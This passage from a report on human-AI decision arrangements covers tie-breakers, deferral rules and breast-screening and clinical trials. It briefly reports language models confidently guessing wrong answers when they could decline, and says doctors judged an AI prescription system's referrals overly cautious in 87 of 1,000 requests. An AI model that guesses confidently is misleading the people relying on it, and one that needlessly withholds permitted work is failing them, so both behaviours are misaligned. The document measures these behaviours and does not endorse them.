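| Both right | 680 | 680 | 680 | 680 |
| Person right, machine wrong | 120 | 96 | 96 | 56 |
| Person wrong, machine right | 170 | 58 | 136 | 121 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 834 | 912 | 857 |

If errors are unrelated, the second-opinion arrangement is right 91.2 percent of the time, compared with 83.4 percent for advice, and 29 percent of cases need a second person. With the observed rates, the arrangement's accuracy falls to 85.7 percent, and it loses most of its lead over advice.

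Shared errors are a large part of the reason. If people's mistakes were independent of the machine's, tie-breakers would do equally well whether the machine was right or wrong. The gap between 71 and 47 percent suggests that cases that mislead the machine often mislead people too. The people in these datasets also averaged roughly 70 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent in the example, so more accurate staff would keep more of the gain.

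The machine alone would be right in 85 percent of cases. In the 290 disputed cases, it is right 170 times, while tie-breakers would be right 177 times at the observed rates. An organisation would therefore need 1,290 human judgments to get seven more correct decisions than the machine would make alone. Berger and colleagues found the arrangement less accurate than the machine alone in all six datasets of their first paper.

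The arrangement looks much better when compared with using several people. In the same six datasets, it beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points, with 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments. In the example with unrelated errors, it uses an average of 1.29 people per case, compared with 2.32 for a vote that calls in a third person only when the first two disagree. That vote is right 89.6 percent of the time. The arrangement therefore makes most sense for an organisation that already has several people judge each case, or that must have a person behind every decision.

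### When there are many possible answers

In a yes-or-no decision, a person and a machine that are both wrong always agree, so comparing their answers won't reveal the error. If a question has thousands of possible answers, their mistakes will often differ, and the disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested mixed groups of doctors and language models on medical diagnosis. They used 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had made of 2,133 written cases, and asked five language models to list the five most likely diagnoses for each case. Software translated all the answers into standard medical codes, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as the same diagnosis. Each diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second place and so on, and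 answers from more accurate sources were given more weight.

Groups of doctors and models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. Adding even one doctor improved a model's results, although four of the five models did better than the average doctor. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34 to 54 percent of cases, and in 30 to 38 percent of those cases an individual doctor had named it.

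The models agreed with each other more than with doctors, especially when the models were wrong. A second model is therefore a poor replacement for a human tie-breaker, since it is more likely than a person is to repeat the first model's mistake.

These gains are probably the largest one could expect. The cases came from an online platform whose editors may have favoured instructive ones, and nobody treated a patient. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are far behind current ones. Adding doctors helped the best model least, so a doctor would probably add less to a current model. In Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, co-author Vito Trianni suggests also using the approach in the legal system. But the method needs past cases with known answers to set the weights, and there are no known answers for what a sentence should have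 been.

### Replacing one of two radiologists

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists already read every mammogram, so a program can replace one of them without adding work to the first stage. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of 55,581 women, tested this in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists and a program read each mammogram separately, and if any of them flagged it, radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman for further tests. Because all three read every mammogram, the researchers could work out what each combination of first readers would have found. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) lists the results.

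| First readers | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| One radiologist and the program | 4.70 | 2.80% |
| Two radiologists and the program | 4.84 | 3.10% |
| The program only | 4.43 | 1.55% |

Replacing one radiologist with the program slightly increased the number of cancers detected and slightly reduced recalls. When the program was the only first reader, it detected almost as many cancers with about half the recalls, although radiologists still discussed the scans it flagged.

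Sossavi and her co-authors also pooled studies from several countries in which a program served as an independent reader. Detection was about the same as with two radiologists, at 0.98 times the usual rate. Recalls were 1.12 times the usual rate, but the margin of error runs from 0.90 to 1.39. Most of these studies were simulations on old scans, which can't show how radiologists would behave. The researchers warn that replacing a reader may just move the work to the discussions that settle disagreements.

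Leaving out those discussions can be worse. In a German simulation, researchers counted a woman as recalled if either the radiologist or the program flagged her scan. Detection stayed the same, but the recall rate could have risen from 13.4 to as much as 25.5 percent.

The people who settle disagreements may also treat a machine's opinion differently from a colleague's. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a follow-up to the Swedish trial by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, found that among women recalled after discussion, cancer was more common if the program had flagged the scan than if a radiologist had. The program's flags may have been better, or the radiologists may have wanted stronger evidence before acting on the program's flags. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers as suggesting "a differential reliance" on the two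 sources, which they think may have reduced the program's benefit.

If they are right, some cancers that the program had found were probably dismissed in the discussion. The evidence is mixed, since in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice did as much damage with an AI label as without one. But it should be easy to hide the source by marking every flag the same way on the image.

### Showing the machine's opinion only when it disagrees

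A hospital can also keep both radiologists and show them the machine's opinion only when it contradicts theirs. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, Scotland. Two radiologists read the scans of 10,889 women as usual, and this process found 106 cancers. The software would have recalled another 1,345 women, and reviewers saw what it had marked only at that point. They recalled 55 of these women and found 11 more cancers, an increase of 10.4 percent.

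The extra reviews increased human reading work by about 6 percent, and about 63 percent of them took 30 seconds or less. They led to the detection of 11 cancers, but also to further tests on 44 women that found no cancer. Four of the 11 cancers were in scans that radiologists had already discussed and cleared, and they changed their decision because of the software's result. Nobody yet knows how many cancers both the readers and the software missed, because the three-year follow-up isn't complete.

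The study also simulated a way to offset the work of the extra reviews. The software would replace the second radiologist whenever it agreed with the first that a woman didn't need a recall, and would still flag suspicious scans that the routine process had cleared. This would have kept the 10.4 percent gain in cancers found, left recalls almost unchanged and reduced human reading by up to 31 percent. The reduction would fall to 19 percent if three people settled each disagreement instead of one. In Sweden's MASAI trial, by contrast, the software acted as a gatekeeper by determining how many radiologists read each scan.

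With this design, a missing opinion looks like agreement. In Aberdeen, a software timeout kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the program, and the program couldn't process those of another 1,260. Two radiologists still read these scans, but in a service that relied on the software, staff might take a missing result as reassurance.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which a language model checks clinicians' notes while they work. A green tick means the model has found no problem, a yellow bell offers a comment that the clinician can ignore, and a red pop-up shows a warning that she must read before she continues. After reading the warning, she can change her plan or keep it.

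In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool that warned them of possible errors, across 39,849 patient visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The tool also ran for the comparison group with its warnings hidden, so the researchers could compare how many of the flagged problems each group resolved. In the first month, clinicians who saw the warnings resolved only slightly more than those who didn't. Penda, which runs the clinics, then introduced coaching and told clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. Afterwards, the clinicians left fewer warnings unresolved.

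In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomised trial with 9,691 patients that found no clear benefit to patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the AI tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The clinicians' notes did improve, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

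Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and judged 918 safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 completely, 573 in part and 232 not at all, and the experts thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 284 cases. Penda's system has no tie-breaker, so the clinician rules on objections to her own plan. This brings back the main weakness of the adviser role, that people tend to keep the answer they already have.

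Some benefits may matter a great deal to a family but be too rare for such a trial to detect, because a single case hardly changes a 14-day average. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a Penda clinician who credits the tool with alerting her to a child's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

Penda's tool also works only from what the clinician has written, so it can't take into account a symptom she didn't ask about. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues studied this problem at two clinics in Nigeria. In 660 visits, health workers drafted a plan, received a language model's comments and revised the plan if they wished. A doctor then examined the same patient independently and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

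The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. Academic doctors who saw only the written records preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. This is a reason for caution about Penda's first study, which also relied on reviews of notes. The health workers followed about a third of the model's suggestions and were barely better than chance at choosing those that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. Missing information was only part of the problem, because the model's comments improved only modestly when the researchers gave it the symptoms the doctor had recorded.

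### Choosing tie-breakers and checking agreement

The arrangement with a tie-breaker fails most clearly when people are bad at the task. In the hotel review dataset, people were right 51 percent of the time and the machine 87 percent. The formula gives an accuracy of about 69 percent, far below the machine alone, because half the cases go to a second person who is little better than chance. Advice also did better than the arrangement, by 6 points, when people saw the machine's answer together with its accuracy.

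An organisation should have its best people break the ties, since they are needed for only a minority of cases. Berger and colleagues ranked people by their unaided accuracy. With a strong performer breaking the ties, the weakest third did 17 points better in this arrangement than with advice, but with another weak performer they did about 1 point worse. Using the machine this way suits a junior doctor who has a senior colleague to break ties, but it may not suit two overworked juniors.

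Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. At the observed rates in the worked example, 290 extra judgments produce 23 more correct decisions than advice does, or about 13 judgments per additional correct decision. That is worthwhile when deciding whether to test someone for cancer, but probably not when deciding whether to grant a parking permit.

The machine's threshold also affects which errors get through. If the machine flags nearly everything, one person's "yes" is usually enough for a positive decision, which suits a search for tumours. If it flags almost nothing, both people usually have to say "yes", which is safer when a positive decision means accusing someone of fraud.

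Cases on which the first person and the machine agree also need checking. In the ten datasets, both were wrong in roughly 10 percent of all cases, and the arrangement sends none of these to a second person. An agency can estimate its own figure by sending the tie-breakers a random sample of agreed cases, mixed in with the disputed ones so that they can't assume someone has already disagreed about a case. If the tie-breakers often reject the agreed answers, the first person and the machine probably share a blind spot, and the agency should investigate those cases before it relies on agreement again.

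## The machine as gatekeeper: which cases a person sees

When a machine gives a second opinion, at least one person still looks at every case. A gatekeeper can save more work because it sends some cases to fewer people or to nobody. One method is sorting, in which software scores every case and staff see only those above a cut-off, as when a benefit office checks the riskiest tenth of its claims. Another is deferral, in which the machine decides the cases it is likely enough to get right and passes the rest to a person.

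Sorting by risk and deferral can send staff quite different cases. Suppose software puts the chance of fraud at 95 percent for one claim, 50 percent for another and 2 percent for a third. If the office sorts by risk, its investigators start with the 95 percent claim. Under deferral, the machine would decide that claim and the 2 percent claim, and a person would get the 50 percent claim, where either decision is as likely to be wrong as right. An office that doesn't want a machine to refuse anyone can let it approve the 2 percent claim and send the other two to staff.

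### When the machine should keep a case

Let *C* be the harm done by an error and *r* the cost of having a person review a case. The machine has a chance *m* of getting this case wrong, and the person has a chance *h*. If the machine keeps the case, the expected cost is *mC*. If a person takes it, the expected cost is *hC* + *r*. The machine should therefore keep the case only when *mC* is less than *hC* + *r*, or, dividing by *C*, when

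*m* < *h* + *r*/*C*

If an error costs 1,000, a review costs 20 and the person errs 10 percent of the time, human review has an expected cost of 120, which is 100 for errors plus 20 for the review. The machine should therefore decide a case itself when its own chance of error is under 12 percent.

The limit depends heavily on how much an error costs. If an error costs 100, a review costs a fifth as much, and the machine can keep cases where its chance of error is up to 30 percent. If an error costs 100,000, the limit falls to 10.02 percent, so the machine has to be about as accurate as the person to keep a case. When staff have time for only 50 of the 80 cases the rule would send them, they should get the 50 where the machine's chance of error exceeds theirs by the most.

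The rule assumes that a case has a right answer and that all errors are equally harmful. If wrongly refusing a claim is worse than wrongly paying one, the office has to calculate the expected harm of each outcome. The rule also leaves out a claimant's interest in having a person decide, so it can't settle whether the machine should be involved in the decision.

### Learning to defer

Using the person's average error rate for *h* can send the wrong cases to people. Suppose an office has 1,000 claims, of which 800 depend on a handwritten letter and 200 on a long income calculation. Staff misjudge 5 percent of the letters and 30 percent of the calculations, or 10 percent overall. The machine misjudges 10 percent of the letters and 20 percent of the calculations. With a limit of 12 percent, the machine would keep the letters and send staff the calculations, the cases they handle worst.

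With separate staff error rates for letters and calculations, the limits are 7 percent and 32 percent, so the machine should do the reverse. The table uses the same costs as before, 1,000 for an error and 20 for a review.

| Arrangement | Errors | Human reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide everything | 100 | 1,000 | 120,000 |
| The machine decides everything | 120 | 0 | 120,000 |
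| The machine keeps letters, staff get calculations | 140 | 200 | 144,000 |
| The machine keeps calculations, staff get letters | 80 | 800 | 96,000 |

Dividing cases between staff and the machine can work better than using either alone, or worse, depending on which cases go to whom. Deciding who should handle a case therefore requires an estimate of how well a person would do on it, as well as a measure of how uncertain the machine's prediction is.

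Engineers call this learning to defer. Madras and colleagues proposed it in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) as a way to improve both fairness and accuracy. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train a model that either predicts or passes the case to an expert. Ordinary training penalises a model for its own mistakes. In learning to defer, the model is penalised for its own error if it keeps a case and for the expert's error if it defers. A model trained this way doesn't need to do well on letters, because it can leave them to staff.

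A count of errors is hard to minimise directly because training works by small adjustments and the count changes only in whole numbers. Mozannar and Sontag therefore used a smooth substitute and proved that it is consistent, which roughly means that with enough data and a flexible enough model, the best solution for the substitute is also the best for the original count.

The method needs past cases for which the office knows both the right answer and what its staff decided. Such cases are often scarce, especially where the decision itself prevented anyone from learning the outcome, as with refused loans. Staff also change as new people join and experienced ones leave, so a division of work based on last year's team may not suit this year's. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) is named after this problem.

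### Machines that guess

Deferral also requires a reliable estimate of *m*, the machine's own chance of error. An agency can test this estimate on old cases. If the machine put its chance of error at about 5 percent in each of 500 cases, it should have got about 25 of them wrong. If it got 75 wrong, the true rate is 15 percent, and in the first example the machine has been deciding cases that should have gone to a person.

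Leading language models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer when they don't know something. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, asks models factual questions in areas such as law, health and business, and lets them decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

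Knowing more doesn't make a model better at recognising what it doesn't know. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 79 percent. Its net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 67, so it must have got about 12 percent of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got only 58 percent right but under 5 percent wrong.

Whether Carbon or Fable is the better gatekeeper depends on the cost of an error. On 1,000 questions, Carbon would make about 46 errors and leave 374 questions to people, while Fable would make about 120 errors and leave 90. The totals below assume that people err on 10 percent of the questions they get and that each review costs 20. If an error costs 1,000, the total is about 91,000 with Carbon and 131,000 with Fable, compared with 120,000 if people answered everything. If an error costs 100, Fable is slightly cheaper, at about 14,700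 against 15,800 for Carbon.

These rates come from tests of factual recall, and an official's case usually comes with a file, so an agency can't use them to predict how often a model will guess about a benefit claim. They do show that the agency has to measure how often its model guesses again each time it changes models. OpenAI's newer flagship guessed more often than its predecessor, and Carbon's rate was 4 percent at its medium reasoning setting and 11 percent at high.

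### Three gates in breast screening

The best evidence on machine gatekeepers comes from breast screening, because programmes screen very large numbers of women and can later find out which of them had cancer. Three recent studies tested gatekeepers that handle low-risk exams in different ways.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, software gave each exam a score from 1 to 10. According to Sossavi and colleagues, one radiologist, instead of the usual two, read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on exams that scored 8 or more. Germany's PRAIM study kept both radiologists, but the software tagged exams as "normal" if it rated them clearly unsuspicious. If a radiologist cleared an exam that the software rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again. In Spain's AITIC trial, led by the radiologist Esperanza Elías-Cabot,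 no radiologist read the exams that the software rated low-risk under the new method, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

| | MASAI | PRAIM | AITIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,934 | 461,818 | 31,301 |
| Who reads low-risk exams | One radiologist | Two, with a "normal" tag for those using the software | Nobody |
| How researchers compared methods | Random assignment | Radiologists chose when to use the software | Both methods on every exam |
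| Human reading | Down 44% | Faster on tagged exams | Down 63.6% |
| Cancers found | Up 29% | Up 17.6% | Up 15.2% |
| Women recalled for tests | 2.2% against 2.0% in early results | Down 2.5%, possibly by chance | Up 14.8% |
| Cancers that appeared later | 1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women | Left to a later follow-up | Not a main outcome |

The last row matters most for a gatekeeper. An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If a gate wrongly clears a woman, her cancer may later be diagnosed as an interval cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that interval cancers are typically more aggressive than others and that their frequency is a central measure of how well a screening test works.

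MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. It tested whether the new method led to over 20 percent more interval cancers than the old one, a margin fixed in advance. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88. The range of plausible values ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its target of staying below 1.20. That range also allows for up to 18 percent more interval cancers, so the difference may be chance, although Lund University put "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline.

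Still, keeping interval cancers roughly level with 44 percent less reading is a very good result. Sensitivity also rose, from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. But sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers raises it even if interval cancers hardly fall. Some of the extra cancers found may never have harmed the women who had them.

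The trial can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the marks on the images, and it covered only one country, one type of scanner and one AI system. Jessie Gommers, the trial's first author, says in ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* that the trial doesn't support replacing radiologists, because at least one radiologist still read every exam.

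PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), is much larger but has a weaker design. During the study, the researchers discovered that some radiologists used the AI software to read the exams it had tagged normal, then switched to their old program for the rest, so the women in the AI group were healthier on average. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to radiologists and types of exam that appeared in both groups. Radiologists found about 8 percent more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group than in the other group before the correction, and 17.6 percent more after it. More than half of the reported gain therefore depends on the correction. It held up when the researchers checked it in several ways, but random assignment would have made it unnecessary.

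Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found that across the field, studies without random assignment showed larger and more precise gains in detection than randomized studies. They point out that we would expect this if differences between the groups had inflated the results.

The alert works like a second opinion that appears only when the software disagrees with the radiologist. It appeared in 2,233 exams. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged normal. Reading would have fallen by 56.7 percent and recalls by 15 percent, and detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the comparison group. This calculation subtracts the 20 cancers that radiologists found in tagged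 exams, but it can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

AITIC tested this more radical gate on real exams. Radiologists also read every exam in the standard way, so no woman had to rely on the software alone. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8 percent, with a plausible range of 9.0 to 20.6 percent, and the trial could not show that the new method was non-inferior on recalls. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that recalls rose from 4.8 to 5.5 percent of women. Per 1,000 women, the new method found one more cancer and recalled seven more women. Many services would accept that trade-off, although it means extra tests for six women who don't have cancer.

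Earlier studies had suggested that recalls would fall. Sossavi and colleagues pooled studies of sorting and found 11 percent fewer recalls, but most of those studies were simulations on old exams. The simplest simulations remove the low-risk exams and keep the radiologists' original verdicts on the others, so recalls cannot rise. In practice, radiologists can change how they read the exams that remain.

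### Choosing the cut-off

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, used 114,229 old mammograms, 864 of them from women with cancer, to show the effects of different cut-offs. They counted the cancers on mammograms that a gate would leave unread and identified which of these radiologists had caught at the time, because a gate does no extra harm by missing a cancer that radiologists would also have missed.

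| | Lower cut-off (0.05) | Higher cut-off (0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Exams nobody reads | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 (0.12%) | 223 (0.26%) |
| Of these, caught by radiologists at the time | 30 | 141 |

At the lower cut-off, the gate saves about 1,370 readings for each cancer it misses that radiologists would have caught. Raising the cut-off saves another 44,093 readings but misses another 111 such cancers, or about one for every 400 readings saved. A service deciding whether to raise the cut-off should use the rate of one in 400, because the average over all unread exams hides how much worse the trade-off becomes.

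Bernstein and colleagues call the higher cut-off mathematically optimal, but they don't recommend either one. The higher cut-off maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which gives equal weight to missing 1 percent of the cancers and reading 1 percent of the healthy exams unnecessarily. Healthy exams outnumber cancers by 131 to one in these data, so one missed cancer counts the same as 131 unnecessary readings. A reading often takes less than a minute, so 131 of them would take a radiologist about two hours, and few people would accept a missed cancer to save that time.

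### People who can't tell they were sorted

Women in MASAI didn't notice the software either, because the appointment was the same for everyone. But a person still read their exams, and the researchers followed the women for two years. Other gatekeeping systems have had neither human review nor follow-up.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used software to score applications for childcare benefit and sent the riskiest to officials for checking. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the software treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials got no explanation of a high score. The Dutch data protection authority had ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Families didn't know that a score had singled them out. The tax authority stopped payments and demanded large sums back, sometimes over small mistakes,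 and many families fell deep into debt. The software was only one cause, since the harsh repayment rules would have hurt anyone they were applied to, but it influenced who had to face those rules.

Software that chooses which cases officials check can also produce evidence that seems to justify its choices. Suppose two groups of 1,000 families apply for a benefit, and 5 percent of the applications in each group contain mistakes. The software sends officials 400 applications from the first group and 100 from the second. If it is no better than chance at picking out mistakes within each group, officials will find about 20 in the first and 5 in the second. The records now show four times as many mistakes in the first group, and a model trained on them will rate that group as even riskier if it doesn't account for the number of checks.

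Job applicants usually know even less. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, alleging that its software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the commission, one applicant found out when she reapplied with a more recent birth date and got an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. Few applicants would think to try this, and they have no other way to tell whether software rejected them for their age or other candidates were stronger.

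A filter can shut out qualified people even if it doesn't use a protected trait. *Hidden Workers* (2021), by Fuller and colleagues at Harvard Business School and Accenture, describes employers who screened out anyone with a long gap in their work history, which excludes many people who have cared for a child or been ill. Of the employers surveyed, 88 percent said their process rejected qualified candidates for skilled jobs because those candidates didn't match the exact criteria. These employers knew this happened but couldn't tell which candidates they had lost.

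The characteristic failure of a machine gatekeeper is that one kind of error stays hidden. Staff see its false alarms every day but never see the cases it wrongly held back. They complain about the false alarms, and the easiest response is to raise the cut-off for passing cases on. That reduces false alarms but wrongly holds back more cases, so the gate appears to improve by every measure available to the staff.

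### Sampling the cases nobody sees

People can estimate how many good cases a machine screens out by reviewing a random sample of its rejections. Suppose a filter rejects 5,000 applicants, and recruiters read 300 of those applications, chosen at random, and find 15 people, or 5 percent, whom they would have interviewed. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the filter probably rejected between 125 and 375 applicants whom recruiters would have interviewed. The employer can then compare that loss with the work the filter saves.

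For an expected error rate *p* and a margin of error *e*, the required sample is about

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96/*e*)²

With *p* at 5 percent and *e* at 2.5 points, this gives 292 cases. Halving the margin requires four times as many. As a rule of thumb, if the reviewers find no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, so a sample of 300 with no errors makes a rate above 1 percent unlikely.

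A sample of 300 is far too small when errors are rare but serious. At the lower cut-off in the mammogram data, 0.12 percent of the unread exams came from women with cancer, so a sample of 300 would have a 70 percent chance of containing no cancers. At the higher cut-off the rate was more than twice as high, but the chance would still be 46 percent. A sample of 8,300 would contain on average about 10 cancers at the lower cut-off and 22 at the higher, which is usually enough to tell the two rates apart. Reading that many exams would use up a fifth of the readings that the lower cut-off saves. A screening service may do better to match its records against a cancer registry, though it would have to wait a year or two for the results.

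Reviewers also miss cancers. Radiologists had caught only 30 of the 49 cancers that the lower cut-off would leave unread, so they might find only six in a sample containing 10. A service that knows its reviewers' sensitivity on such cases can estimate the true number by dividing the number found by that sensitivity.

Some groups need a larger share of the sample than they have of the rejected applicants. If only a tenth of the rejected applicants are over 55, a sample of 300 contains about 30 of them, and an error rate estimated from 30 people is too imprecise to be much use. The employer can draw an extra 270 applications from this group and weight the results when it calculates the overall rate. It can do the same for cases just below the cut-off, where errors are probably most common. But it should keep sampling the lowest scores, because a serious fault in the software could give a good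 applicant a very low score.

When a machine selects people for scrutiny, officials also need to check a random sample. If Dutch officials had checked a few hundred randomly chosen applications from each group, they could have estimated each group's error rate without relying on the software.

### How the gate changes the people behind it

The deferral rule treats the person's error rate as fixed, but choosing which cases the person sees can change it. In the mammogram data, 0.76 percent of all exams came from women with cancer, compared with 2.2 percent of the exams left after the higher cut-off. Bernstein and colleagues expect that radiologists may find more cancers in such a group because they have fewer exams to read, encounter cancer more often and know that the software selected these exams. For the same reasons, they may also recall more healthy women.

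The estimated safety of a cut-off depends on the size of this effect. Suppose radiologists caught 30 percent of the cancers they previously missed among the exams they still read. At the lower cut-off, that would add 39 cancers, more than the 30 lost. At the higher cut-off, it would add 20, leaving a net loss of 121. The 30 percent is only an illustration, and if radiologists didn't improve at all, even the lower cut-off would lose 30 cancers. The gains and losses also fall on different women, so even if the totals balanced, some women's cancers would be missed because nobody read their exams.

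In AITIC, detection and recalls both rose among women who had ordinary mammograms, which fits this account. Both were stable among women who had tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image. But the radiologists also had the software's help on the exams they read, so the trial can't show how much of the change came from the different mix of exams.

PRAIM's software offered the opposite mix, a list of only the exams tagged normal, for quick reading one after another. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged exams and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They found cancer in 1.3 of every 10,000 tagged exams in the AI group and 2.3 in the comparison group, where the software had classified the exams in the same way but radiologists didn't use its viewer to report them. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, but those in the AI group recalled slightly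 more of the women with tagged exams, the counts are only 20 and 25 cancers, and the groups were not randomly assigned. The difference is a reason to investigate and to avoid treating a quick look at a tagged exam as equal to an ordinary reading.

For the same reason, an agency should mix the random sample of screened-out cases into the ordinary queue without a label, as it would with a sample of agreed cases. This also gives reviewers some easy cases to compare the hard ones with. The agency can add a few old cases with known answers to measure how often reviewers now make mistakes.

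If that rate has risen from 10 to 16 percent, the rule in the first example would let the machine keep cases with an error chance of up to 18 percent instead of 12. Part of the rise may be because the remaining cases are harder. But if staff have become worse at cases they used to handle well, raising the limit would give them even less practice. The agency should then send staff more of the ordinary cases that the rule would leave to the machine.

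## The machine as final decision-maker: staged release, audit and appeal

A gatekeeper that decides the easy cases itself is the final decision-maker for those cases. Nobody approves its output before it takes effect, so people can limit the harm only by releasing the machine in stages, auditing what it has done and hearing appeals. How well these safeguards work depends a good deal on what the machine decides, because a wrongly renewed prescription affects a person very differently from a wrong accusation of fraud.

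### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah became the first American state to let an AI system legally take part in renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system belongs to the start-up Doctronic. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for companies testing AI, and the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for 12 months.

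The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. A patient proves her identity, photographs the label on her medicine and answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. It must pass the case to a doctor if the information conflicts or the case looks complicated, and the patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

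The pilot covers about 190 common drugs. According to the Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion was evidently incomplete, because the Office also proposed in the memo to require current laboratory results from patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots and a recent blood test from patients on one diuretic. It also proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists one drug as removed.

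The contract has three stages. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision afterwards. From then on they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Press accounts describe the stages differently. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, but the contract sets no quota by category. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so 250 patients would average about 28 per class, and few of the 250 might take blood thinners. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second stage in which the company checks only 10 percent of cases, followed by random sampling. If that is right, doctors would check about 100 of the next 1,000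 patients instead of all of them.

### What the first five months showed

In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The table converts the percentages from TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's article into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| **Software recommended renewal** | **720** |
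| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor approved | 43 |
| Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| **Software passed the request to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| Doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97 percent.

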